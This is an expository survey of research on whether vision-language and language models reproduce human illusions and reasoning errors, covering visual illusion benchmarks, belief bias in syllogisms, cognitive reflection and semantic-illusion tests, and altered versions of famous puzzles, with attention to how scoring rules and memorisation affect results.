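When a tester shows a model the Müller-Lyer arrows and asks which line is longer, the correct answer depends on what the test measures. The lines are equal in length, but people see the one with the spreading fins as longer, so a test of whether the model sees as people do should count that line as the correct answer. A model that answers "equal" for 50 classic illusions of this kind scores 100% if graded on the physical picture and 0% if graded on matching human perception.

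An engineer measuring cracks in photographs of a bridge needs the physical truth, while a psychologist looking for a model of human vision needs the human answer. A report that a model "got 80% of the illusions right" therefore means little until the reader knows which kind of answer the testers counted as right. The wording of the question doesn't always make this clear, because someone asked which line "is longer" may reply with what they see or with what they know.

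### Networks that had never read about illusions

Researchers found illusion-like responses in neural networks before vision-language models became common. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that networks trained for prediction reproduced illusory motion. In 2019 Gomez-Villa and colleagues reported that illusions could deceive convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small patches. In 2021 Sun and Dekel found an illusion-like response to the scintillating grid in networks trained to classify photographs.

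These networks could not describe images, so researchers typically compared their internal activity with the way an illusion shifts human perception. Yang and colleagues suggest that brains and networks both have to extract useful information from limited input and may arrive at similar shortcuts, such as exaggerating the contrast at edges. These early results have an advantage over most later ones because the networks were trained on images and not text, so they can't have been repeating textbook descriptions of the illusions.

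In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested 12 models that answer in words, from four families, each in several sizes. They used a human-like rule and 100 pictures of five kinds of illusion, which gave 1,600 test questions. In every picture, two objects were physically identical but looked different to people.

In the main task, a model saw two identical objects first in a plain picture and then in an illusion. Answering "same" and then "different" counted as human-like, while answering "same" both times counted as showing no illusion. If a model answered "different" for the plain picture, the researchers excluded the pair because the model had failed at basic vision. On average, 15.6% of the results were human-like and 35.4% showed no illusion. In the remaining half or so, the models misjudged the plain picture or gave an unusable answer, so the low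 agreement with people is partly due to poor basic vision.

In two other tasks, the model had to match people's answers on both a picture and a version of it with the objects swapped. The best scores were 14.0% and 11.2%. Random guessing between the two options would score 25%, so the models probably often gave the same answer to both pictures. They did better when they had to draw a box around, say, "the smaller orange ball", with the best model matching people 44.5% of the time.

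Larger models tended to respond more like people. In the main task, the smallest version of Unified-IO gave 33 human-like results and 221 that showed no illusion, while the largest gave 142 and 34. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning patterns in human-produced data, including the effects of human illusions. But the evidence for a general trend is modest. The statistical tests covered two model families with four sizes each, and only three of the eight correlations were significant. In a third family, LLaVA, the larger version gave fewer human-like results than the smaller one.

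### Ullman's ten altered illusions

Ullman's experiment in December 2024 tested whether models recognized famous illusions without looking closely. He chose ten.

| Illusion | What people see |
|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer arrows | Equal lines that look unequal |
| Grid | Gray blobs that appear where the white lines cross |
| Duck-rabbit | A head that could belong to either animal |
| Ebbinghaus circles | Equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them |
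| Checker shadow | Equally bright squares that look dark and light |
| Impossible elephant | An elephant with an unclear number of legs |
| Kanizsa triangle | A triangle suggested by separate fragments |
| Café wall | Straight lines that look bent |
| Cornsweet edge | Equally bright blocks that look different |
| Confetti | Circles of one color that seem to have several |

For each illusion he made an altered illusion, which resembles the famous picture but contains no trick. One Müller-Lyer line really was far longer than the other, the grid really had gray blobs, and the duck picture showed only a duck. He also made simplified control pictures for every illusion except the elephant, to check that a model could answer the basic question. For instance, if a model says that any two lines are equal, its failure on the altered Müller-Lyer lines has nothing to do with illusions.

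The study covered eight vision-language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini Pro Vision, miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5. Each picture came with a simple question, such as which line was longer or how many triangles there were.

Ullman scored the models leniently, using human perception as the standard. For an original illusion, a model got 1 point if it described what people see or said the picture was an illusion. For an altered illusion or a control, it got 1 point only if it described the picture correctly, as a person would. He did not test human participants, because he considered it obvious that people would see the long line as long.

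None of the models showed the same pattern of answers as humans. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini recognized the original illusions, but they also labeled most of the altered pictures and even some of the controls as illusions. The mistakes on the controls surprised Ullman, because he had not designed those pictures to resemble anything famous. The other five models gave mixed answers and often failed the controls, so their mistakes on the altered pictures are hard to interpret.

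He then repeated the test with the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini labeled all or nearly all the altered pictures as illusions, and they also did much worse on the controls. The other five models' results changed little. The second result is weaker evidence about vision than the first, because the added words were false for the altered pictures and the models may have relied on the user's wording. Nothing in the original questions suggested a trick.

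The whole experiment used only 29 pictures, so one altered picture changed a model's score by 10 percentage points. That is enough to show that the mistake occurs, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. (The next case covers verbal puzzles that researchers altered in a similar way.)

### Four patterns of answers

Ullman described four patterns of answers a model could give across the three kinds of picture. In this version, the model is always asked which line is longer, blue or red. The lines in the original illusion are equal, but the blue one looks longer. In the altered illusion and the control, the blue line really is longer. The last two columns give the scores for the three pictures in order.

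| Pattern | Original | Altered | Control | Human-like rule | Physical-truth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Blue | Blue | Blue | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Recall | "An illusion: they are equal" | "An illusion: they are equal" | Blue | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Objective | Equal | Blue | Blue | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Flat | Blue | Blue | Blue | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The recall pattern suggests that the model recognized the figure and repeated the usual explanation. The model passes the control, so it can compare lines, but it doesn't do so when the arrowheads are there. Of the three pictures, only the altered one reveals this. A test with only original illusions would miss it, because a model with this pattern gets full marks on them under either rule.

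Answers that match the lines' actual lengths imply that the model measures the lines and that the arrowheads don't distort its answers. Such a model would be good at measuring length, though it wouldn't respond to the illusion as a person does.

A flat pattern means the answer doesn't depend on the picture. Here the model outputs "blue" every time and happens to look perfectly human, but if it always output "red", it would score zero on all three pictures under the human-like rule. Ullman's flat model therefore averages 0.5 over many pictures. A tester can identify a flat model from a single illusion by swapping the objects, as Zhang and colleagues did, and checking whether the answer changes.

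A model that shows the human pattern may have humanlike vision, but it could also get the same answers by measuring accurately, recognizing the figure, and knowing what people say about it. The three leading models Ullman tested came closest to the recall pattern, except that they also identified some of the controls as illusions.

### Perceiving and recalling in VI-Probe

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built VI-Probe, a much larger test that covers 27 illusions of size, color and orientation. They tested 15 models: three versions of GPT-5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and seven Qwen models.

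VI-Probe uses the physical-truth rule. A typical question is whether two lines are the same length, and the correct answer is "yes" for the original illusion and "no" for the altered one. Each picture has a matched control without the misleading surroundings, such as the arrowheads.

The researchers varied the pictures and the wording separately. They made the altered pictures at ten strengths and asked each question in two opposite forms, such as "Are the lines the same length?" and "Are the lines different in length?" A picture counted as correct only if the model got both right, which helps identify models that can't handle the question itself. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both forms 47% of the time, so its failures are weak evidence about its vision.

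| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Control, no real difference | Control, real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same average, about 48%, across the original illusions and the altered pictures. GPT-5 nearly always answered that there was no real difference, which was right for the originals and wrong for the altered pictures, while Haiku did about equally well on both.

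The controls, which remove the misleading surroundings, show how much of GPT-5's failure comes from the illusion. GPT-5 still missed almost half of the real differences in the controls, so some of them were hard for it to see. But its accuracy fell 87 points from the original illusions to the altered ones, and only 44 points between the matching controls. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second to get the illusion multiplier, R, which is about 2 for GPT-5. They take a value above 1 as a sign that memory is overriding vision.

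A low R is harder to interpret. It was 0.23 for Haiku and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but Haiku noticed half of the real differences in the altered illusions and Qwen noticed only one in seven. Qwen's R is low because the model did badly on the altered pictures with or without the misleading surroundings. The four accuracies are therefore more informative than the ratio.

GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at all ten strengths, while its accuracy on the matching controls varied between about 25% and 70%. People also judged some of the pictures, and many models kept giving the wrong answer at strengths well above the point at which people reliably noticed the change. However, accuracy on the controls generally fell as the strength increased, which is puzzling because a larger real difference should be easier to see.

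In the most direct test of recall, the team removed the objects that the question was about. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, they deleted the two central circles and left the surrounding ones. Every time, GPT-5 still answered that the central circles were the same size. None of the Claude or Qwen models did so. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, they left only the arrowheads, and most models answered as if the lines were there. This result is less conclusive because a model might have been comparing the gaps between the arrowheads.

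A model's accuracy on one illusion doesn't always carry over to another. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer pictures right but none of the altered Ebbinghaus ones.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Sun and colleagues also tried instructing models to rely on "direct visual perception" and set aside prior knowledge. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered pictures but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 can compare the objects when it stops recalling, but can only switch between recalling everything and recalling nothing.

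The 66% is weaker evidence of good vision than it seems, because a model that called every pair different would score 100% on the altered pictures and 0% on the originals. The average of GPT-5's two scores fell from 50% to 40%. With the same instructions, though, GPT-5 still answered correctly on every control picture in which the objects were equal. It had apparently begun to call equal objects unequal only when the misleading surroundings were present, which is the mistake people make. Either the surroundings distort its comparisons, or it took the instructions as a request to say how the picture looks.

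Editing the picture can work better than changing the instructions. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on original and altered illusions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% unaided on a sample of 63 pictures. With edited pictures, special prompts and a majority vote over five attempts, it scored 90.48% on the full set of 630, including 82.38% on the altered pictures. For many of the size illusions, the software isolated the two shapes and laid one over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring. This makes the system measure more reliably, but spotting a ring is a different task from judging two circles in misleading surroundings.

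### VIA-Bench and the model with no image

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and visual anomalies, such as a hand with six fingers. VIA-Bench also uses the physical-truth rule. People averaged 93.30%, and the best of more than 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring method. Hou and colleagues marked each answer twice, once with a program that looked for the chosen option in a fixed format and once with a language model as judge. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro got 69.87% from the program and 99.36% from the judge. The published average combines both methods. With the judge's marks alone, Gemini 3 Pro would average about 74%, still well below people's scores.

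The team also gave GPT-4 Turbo the questions without images. The table shows the judge's marks for the models in three of the six categories.

| | Motion illusions | Geometric and spatial illusions | Visual anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32.69% | 29.63% | 28.45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no image | 87.95% | 61.11% | 2.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.36% | 89.88% | 44.49% |
| People | 100.00% | 98.75% | 87.45% |

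A model that isn't shown the images can answer most of the motion questions by relying on the fact that a still picture doesn't move. A high score on these questions is therefore almost no evidence of perception. OpenAI's o3 scored 90.51% with the images, less than three percentage points above the model that wasn't shown them. o3's score would be about the same if it had ignored the images, though this doesn't prove that it did.

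The same doubt applies to the human score. The participants presumably saw the patterns drift, as most people do, and answered that nothing was moving. They could have scored 100% without looking at the patterns, so their score in this category measures what they knew about pictures.

Low scores are also ambiguous. InternVL3.5-38B got 4.49% of the motion questions right, far below random guessing. It may have reported the motion that people see. If so, the same answers would have earned a high score under a scoring rule that counts human-like answers as correct.

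Altered illusions would normally solve this problem, because a model that recites the usual answer gets them wrong. But an altered motion illusion would have to actually move, which a still image can't do. Testers would need video, or a question whose answer varies between still images, such as which way a pattern seems to turn.

The anomalies are a much better test. Without images, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.85%, presumably because it chose the normal answer, such as five fingers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.49%, so it must have used at least some of what was in the pictures. Its score was about half the human score, and the gap between models and people is most convincing on the anomalies.

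The result without images also helps explain an apparent benefit of reasoning. When the team told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step, its score on motion illusions rose from 79% to 94%. Its answers showed that it was reasoning from the fact that images are static and hadn't become any better at seeing.

### Photographs and hidden letters

Researchers have looked for pictures that models are less likely to have memorized. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs of real scenes that fool people, for example because one object seems to be part of another. They wrote more than 3,000 questions and marked the answers against what was really in the photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.39% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.22%, mostly without extended reasoning. The photographs are not textbook illusions, but the team found them by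 searching the web for optical illusions, so models may have seen some alongside an explanation.

Recall can't explain every failure. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hid letters, digits and Chinese characters in textured patterns and realistic scenes. The characters are really there, so the correct answer is the same under both scoring rules. Ten people read about 99% of them, often by squinting or moving back from the screen. GPT-5.2 read 89.1% of the characters on a plain background, but only 9.3% in the patterns and 3.3% in the scenes.

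The researchers then imitated squinting by filtering out fine detail and shrinking the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 87.3% on the patterns and from 3.8% to 77.2% on the scenes. The model could evidently identify the characters without the distracting detail, so its difficulty was separating them from the background.

### "Which is longer?" and "Which looks longer?"

In October 2026, Watanabe tested two newer Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, for *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026). He asked which line was actually longer in one condition and which line looked longer in others, applying both meanings of "correct" to the same pictures. Some questions also included a warning, the name of the illusion, the true answer or a false one.

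The study used 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers. Each illusion had a reversed version, in which the misleading surroundings favored the other answer or took another form, and a control version without the misleading surroundings. The models ran with and without written reasoning ("thinking").

Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked about the physical fact. It gave illusory answers again when asked about appearance, even when the question stated the truth. When the question said that the lines were the same length and asked which looked longer "even so", Sonnet with thinking gave the illusory answer 87% of the time.

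That wording can lead the model to name one of the lines, so Watanabe also used a stricter measure. It counts only the answers that named a side and gives the percentage that named the side people would choose. A model that always answers "top" gets 50%, because the reversed version moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet with thinking got 85% on this measure after being told the truth, and 100% for the Müller-Lyer arrows. Haiku without thinking gave the illusory answer 71% of the time but got only 55% on the stricter measure, so most of its illusory answers came from a preference for one position.

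Some of the answers still came from recognizing the figure. In at least 90% of cases, the models said that a Kanizsa figure contained a triangle, even when its pieces faced outward and a person would see no triangle. They also reported motion or shimmering in two patterns from which Watanabe had removed the cause of the effect. Ullman found the same result in models almost two years older.

The near-perfect answers about physical facts don't show that Sonnet 5.5 has overcome the problem in VI-Probe. Sonnet could detect real differences of 10%, but Watanabe included these only in control pictures without the misleading surroundings, so the lines in his Müller-Lyer arrows were always equal. A model that recognized the figure and recalled that its lines are equal would have answered the factual question correctly every time.

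The answers about appearance are also ambiguous, as Watanabe acknowledges. The fins may distort Sonnet's comparison of the lines, as they do for people. Sonnet may also have learned that people say the line with spreading fins looks longer. In that case, it could answer from the direction of the fins alone, and its answers would still follow the reversed pictures.

### An illusion the models could not name

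Models are less likely to recall the answer to an illusion that few people have written about. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots on the far right, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot.

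On average, the 131 human participants chose a dot between the fourth and fifth from the top, and only six answered correctly. Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also chose dots that were too low and answered correctly in two of 299 trials. In a separate check, none of the four models tested could name the illusion in 80 attempts, although the three commercial ones easily named the Müller-Lyer arrows.

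The team then looked inside one of the five models, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate the slope of the line from the part of Qwen that processes images, and its estimates were off by only about 2 degrees on average. The correct dot was also the leading candidate in the middle layers of the language part, before later layers replaced it with an answer near the middle of the column. Telling Qwen to ignore prior knowledge made no difference. The researchers suggest that models learn general habits of human perception from the way people describe pictures, and can apply them to a figure they have never seen.

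The position of the correct dot makes this comparison with people less convincing. The line points to the top of the column, so every mistake is too low, and a model that was unsure and picked a number near the middle would seem to share the human illusion. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with a line that points to a dot in the middle of the column. A model that preferred middle numbers would then answer correctly, while a model with a humanlike illusion would not.

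## Trick questions and misleading content in language

Like the Müller-Lyer arrows, a written question can lead most people to the same wrong answer. A true conclusion can make a bad argument look good, and a sentence can sound fine until the reader tries to explain what it means. Models trained on human writing may make the same mistakes as people. They may also answer the famous examples from memory.

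### Whales that walk

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives examples in which logic and belief conflict. One is "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk." This is valid, because whales would have to walk if all mammals did. Another is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but the argument is invalid, since mice also need water and are not flowers.

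People often judge a logical argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 study by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. This is a content effect, meaning that reasoning accuracy changes with what a problem is about, even though its logical form stays the same.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models for content effects on three tasks. They wrote new items to avoid contamination. A later version covers five models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

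| Task | Example | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Completing an inference | If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles? | None detected in people or models, which were nearly always right |
| Judging syllogisms | Is the argument about roses valid? | Significant in people and all five models |
| Choosing cards | Which two of four cards would test a rule? | Significant in people and three models, borderline in the other two |

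The third task is the four-card problem that GPT-3 solved only in its familiar form. The rule to check can be arbitrary, such as that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. It can also be realistic, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, with cards that show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Both versions have the same logic, but it is much easier to see in the realistic one that the "beer" and "16" cards need checking.

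Participants had to pick exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only on the realistic rules.

The models usually did better than people on the cards, and made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3. Models did this less often, but more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as the soda. A similar content effect is therefore weak evidence that models and people reason in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied human mistakes from their training data, or may have learned to favor believable statements because most of the text they have to predict is believable.

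### Belief and logic in newer models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They adapted 40 from earlier studies of people, then made further versions by replacing the real words with nonsense, switching the order of the premises, or both. They measured bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when the two conflict.

The best models had almost no bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% when logic and belief agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. It also gave the same answer to the real and nonsense versions of an argument about 99% of the time, so it probably hadn't just memorized answers to the published items.

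Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had the largest published bias, at 46.9 percentage points. But much of this comes from how the researchers grouped the items. They counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left 64 invalid arguments among the 82 where logic and belief agree, and only 20 among the 78 where the two conflict. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of what it was about, would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points.

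Llama came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, accepted 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. If those rates were the same for believable and unbelievable conclusions, its bias would be about 30 points, close to the published figure of 28. Its apparent belief bias could therefore come entirely from a tendency to reject arguments.

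A balanced set of items avoids this problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an academic competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found a strong content effect in Qwen 3 4B, a small model. It also warns that the competition's ranking formula can penalize very accurate systems too heavily when the sample is small, because a few chance errors may look like bias.

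Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't always remove the effect. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was given an invalid argument concluding "No birds are cows" and called it a classic example of a valid argument. The model's explanation relied on the fact that birds obviously aren't cows. The best models now rarely make the human mistake on simple syllogisms, but some weaker ones still do.

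### The potato and the camera

Suppose a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents. Many people would say 40 cents, but then the potato would cost $1.40 and the two together $1.80.

The cognitive reflection test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested 455 people and OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on 150 new problems of this type, in three kinds, and on 50 questions that contain a false assumption.

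| | Reflection test: correct | Reflection test: tempting mistake | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | about 95% | 0% | 88% |

Models made the tempting mistake more often as they grew, but ChatGPT rarely made it. The earliest models made it less than 5% of the time because they rarely understood the question well enough to be misled. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". A test that counted only the tempting mistakes would therefore give GPT-1 and GPT-4 almost the same score.

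Some of the early correct answers were also accidental. One kind of problem asks, for example, how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours. A model can get the correct answer, 7 hours, by repeating the most common number in the question. Two smaller versions of GPT-3 each got 15% of the whole test right, and all but one of their correct answers were to problems of this kind.

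ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, which explains part of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, it gave the tempting wrong answer 29% of the time, down from 80%. Its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it made more mistakes of other kinds. GPT-4's score fell only to 88% when it was told to answer without explanation, so it didn't need written steps for most of the problems.

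The items were new, but they followed familiar patterns. In the third kind of problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, so it covers half the lake on day 47. Subtracting one from the number given solves every problem of this kind. After seven solved examples, GPT-3's score on these problems rose from 12% to 92%.

The researchers think ChatGPT probably saw enough similar problems in training to answer these without working them out. A patch that quadruples every day would be a better test. It would cover half the lake half a day before it covered the whole lake, so a model that subtracted one day would get the wrong answer.

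The study is too old to include current reasoning models, whose written steps should help them do at least as well as GPT-4. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to write new items for the test instead of answering existing ones. Each item needed an obvious wrong answer and a single right one, and had to differ substantially from published items. The paper reports systematic failures, but a model that writes trick questions badly could still answer them well.

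### Moses and the ark

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people often answer two, even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. The 50 questions with false assumptions in Hagendorff and colleagues' study are new examples. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills, and another asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. (It is in Barcelona.)

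A model may answer "Gaudí" because it failed to detect the mistake or because it lacks information about where the church is. The researchers therefore started a new session after each such answer and asked for the missing fact directly. They counted the original answer as a semantic illusion only if the model then answered correctly. By this standard, GPT-3 showed the illusion on 72% of the questions, while 64% of people gave the tempting answer.

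Telling GPT-3 to check the questions for invalid assumptions raised its accuracy from 18% to 54%. It evidently already had the knowledge to detect many of the mistakes, so the 18% score understated its competence.

A learned pattern is a less plausible explanation for GPT-4's 88% than for its score on the reflection test, because no single formula solves these questions. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, far too small to account for GPT-4's lead over people. The scores show that the human mistake had become uncommon by GPT-4, but they predate reasoning models, so they don't show whether it has since disappeared.

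### Sentences that only seem to make sense

People also accept some sentences that are ungrammatical or don't mean what they seem to. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested three kinds of these sentences on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, with 32 sets of sentences for each kind.

| Sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | It sets a number of people against one person |
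| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Taken literally, it means that we should ignore head injuries |
| The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear. | "Ever" needs a negative that applies to it, but "no" applies only to the villager |

The second sentence, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored," is the hardest to interpret correctly. "No dog is too small to be trained" means that people can train every dog, however small. By the same grammar, the sentence about head injuries means that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial. Most readers think it means that no head injury should be ignored, probably because that is the sensible thing to say.

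The researchers did not ask the models for an opinion. They measured how unexpected the models found each sentence, partly through the surprisal of one important word. For GPT-2 and GPT-3 this is

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

If a model gives "ever" a probability of 1 in 8, the word's surprisal is 3. If the probability is 1 in 32, the surprisal is 5. The other measure, perplexity, is 2 to the power of the average surprisal across the sentence.

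A model shows the illusion if the misleading sentence scores as less unexpected than a plainly bad one. In the hunter example, the bad sentence replaces "no villager" with "the villager". Testing four models with two measures gives eight results for each kind of sentence. The illusion appeared in two of the eight for the Russia sentences, two for the head injury sentences and four for the hunter sentences. All four models showed the hunter illusion when measured by surprisal and none did when measured by perplexity, so the choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of model.

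Even the apparent success with the hunter is doubtful. People aren't fooled when the negative word is "never", but all four models were, as measured by surprisal. They may have learned only that "ever" tends to follow a negative word, wherever that word appears in the sentence.

A model that resists an illusion does not necessarily understand the sentence. When researchers tested longer versions, such as "too trivial to not be ignored", the models preferred the implausible sentences to the plausible ones. They had trouble with multiple negatives, so they may have resisted the head-injury illusion without working out the literal meaning.

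All four models are older than GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers recommend more direct tests, such as asking a model to paraphrase the sentence. But the answers might not agree with the probabilities, as Hu and Frank found when they tested small models.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, which many people refuse to believe.

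*Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem without the step that makes it hard. The host opens no door and just asks whether the contestant would like door 2 instead of door 1. Each door has a one-in-three chance, so switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus called this the Monty Hall problem and answered that it is always better to switch. Williams and Huckle found the question by asking GPT-4 Turbo to suggest puzzles that might fool it.

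People who get the original puzzle wrong usually assume that the two closed doors must be equally likely, and miss what the host's choice reveals. Claude made a different mistake, giving the correct answer to the original when it had been asked a different question. A person might do the same by reading too quickly, but probably only if they already knew the puzzle well. Vision-language models made a similar mistake on Ullman's altered illusions.

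Seven models scored between 16% and 38% on Williams and Huckle's 30 questions, while 14 people averaged 86%. But Williams and Huckle kept a question only if at least one model had failed it, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail easy questions. Several questions also aren't altered versions of familiar puzzles. One asks for the number of Ls in "LOLLAPALOOZA", which a model might get wrong without recalling the answer to another puzzle.

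To show that a model fails an altered puzzle because it recalls the original, testers need the original puzzle, the altered one, and an equally easy problem that doesn't resemble the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) used all three in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles, then had AI models reword 64 of these with a different setting and checked the results.

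One original puzzle concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can they all end up the same color? Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colors by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up one color, the other two colors must both fall to zero, so the difference between those two must have been a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so this is impossible.

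In the trivial version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the chameleons can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. The reworded version is about football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival.

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Trivial versions (64 only) | Reworded versions (64 only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
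| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

All the models did worse on the easier puzzles, though the drop was generally smaller for reasoning models. They all did better when the wording no longer resembled the original, which suggests that recall was part of the problem. o3's gain of 5 points amounts to about three questions and could be due to chance.

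Recall may not be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed about a third of the reworded puzzles. Some of these may be harder than they look. The rewording may also be too mild to prevent recall, since a puzzle about fans who change teams in pairs is very similar to one about chameleons that change color in pairs.

A model can also give the correct final answer without justifying it. o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all become the same color, but it only showed that the original proof of impossibility no longer applied, and never found the obvious way to do it. Malek and colleagues read the full solutions to find such cases. They also found that o1 got 22 of the 97 trivial versions wrong while repeating the original puzzle's solution almost exactly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same for 20.

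*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants. Prompts that encouraged careful thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

Reasoning models can also be unreliable when the correct method stays the same. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* varied a short common-sense math problem without changing its structure or difficulty. Accuracy still fluctuated strongly, even for R1 and o1-mini. Results on control problems suggested that the models had no trouble reading the text or the numbers. Some failures on altered versions of famous puzzles may therefore come from this general instability and have little to do with the originals.

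Newer models have replaced all of these, and the newer models' scores on the same altered puzzles would be hard to interpret because Williams and Huckle's questions have been public since 2024. A model may now have memorized that switching makes no difference when the host opens no door. A tester could instead put prizes behind two of the three doors and have the host knowingly reveal one of them behind a door the contestant didn't choose. The contestant's own door then has a two-in-three chance of hiding the other prize, so the right answer is to stay. A model that recalled "switch" or "it makes no difference" from the earlier versions would get it wrong.

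## Should a machine make human mistakes?

A model loses a mark whether it overlooks that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah or miscounts the Ls in "LOLLAPALOOZA", but only the first is a mistake that many people make. Whether humanlike mistakes are good or bad depends on what the model is for. Two test-takers can get the same score and fail on completely different items, so researchers studying this question need a way to measure how similar two sets of mistakes are.

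### Error consistency

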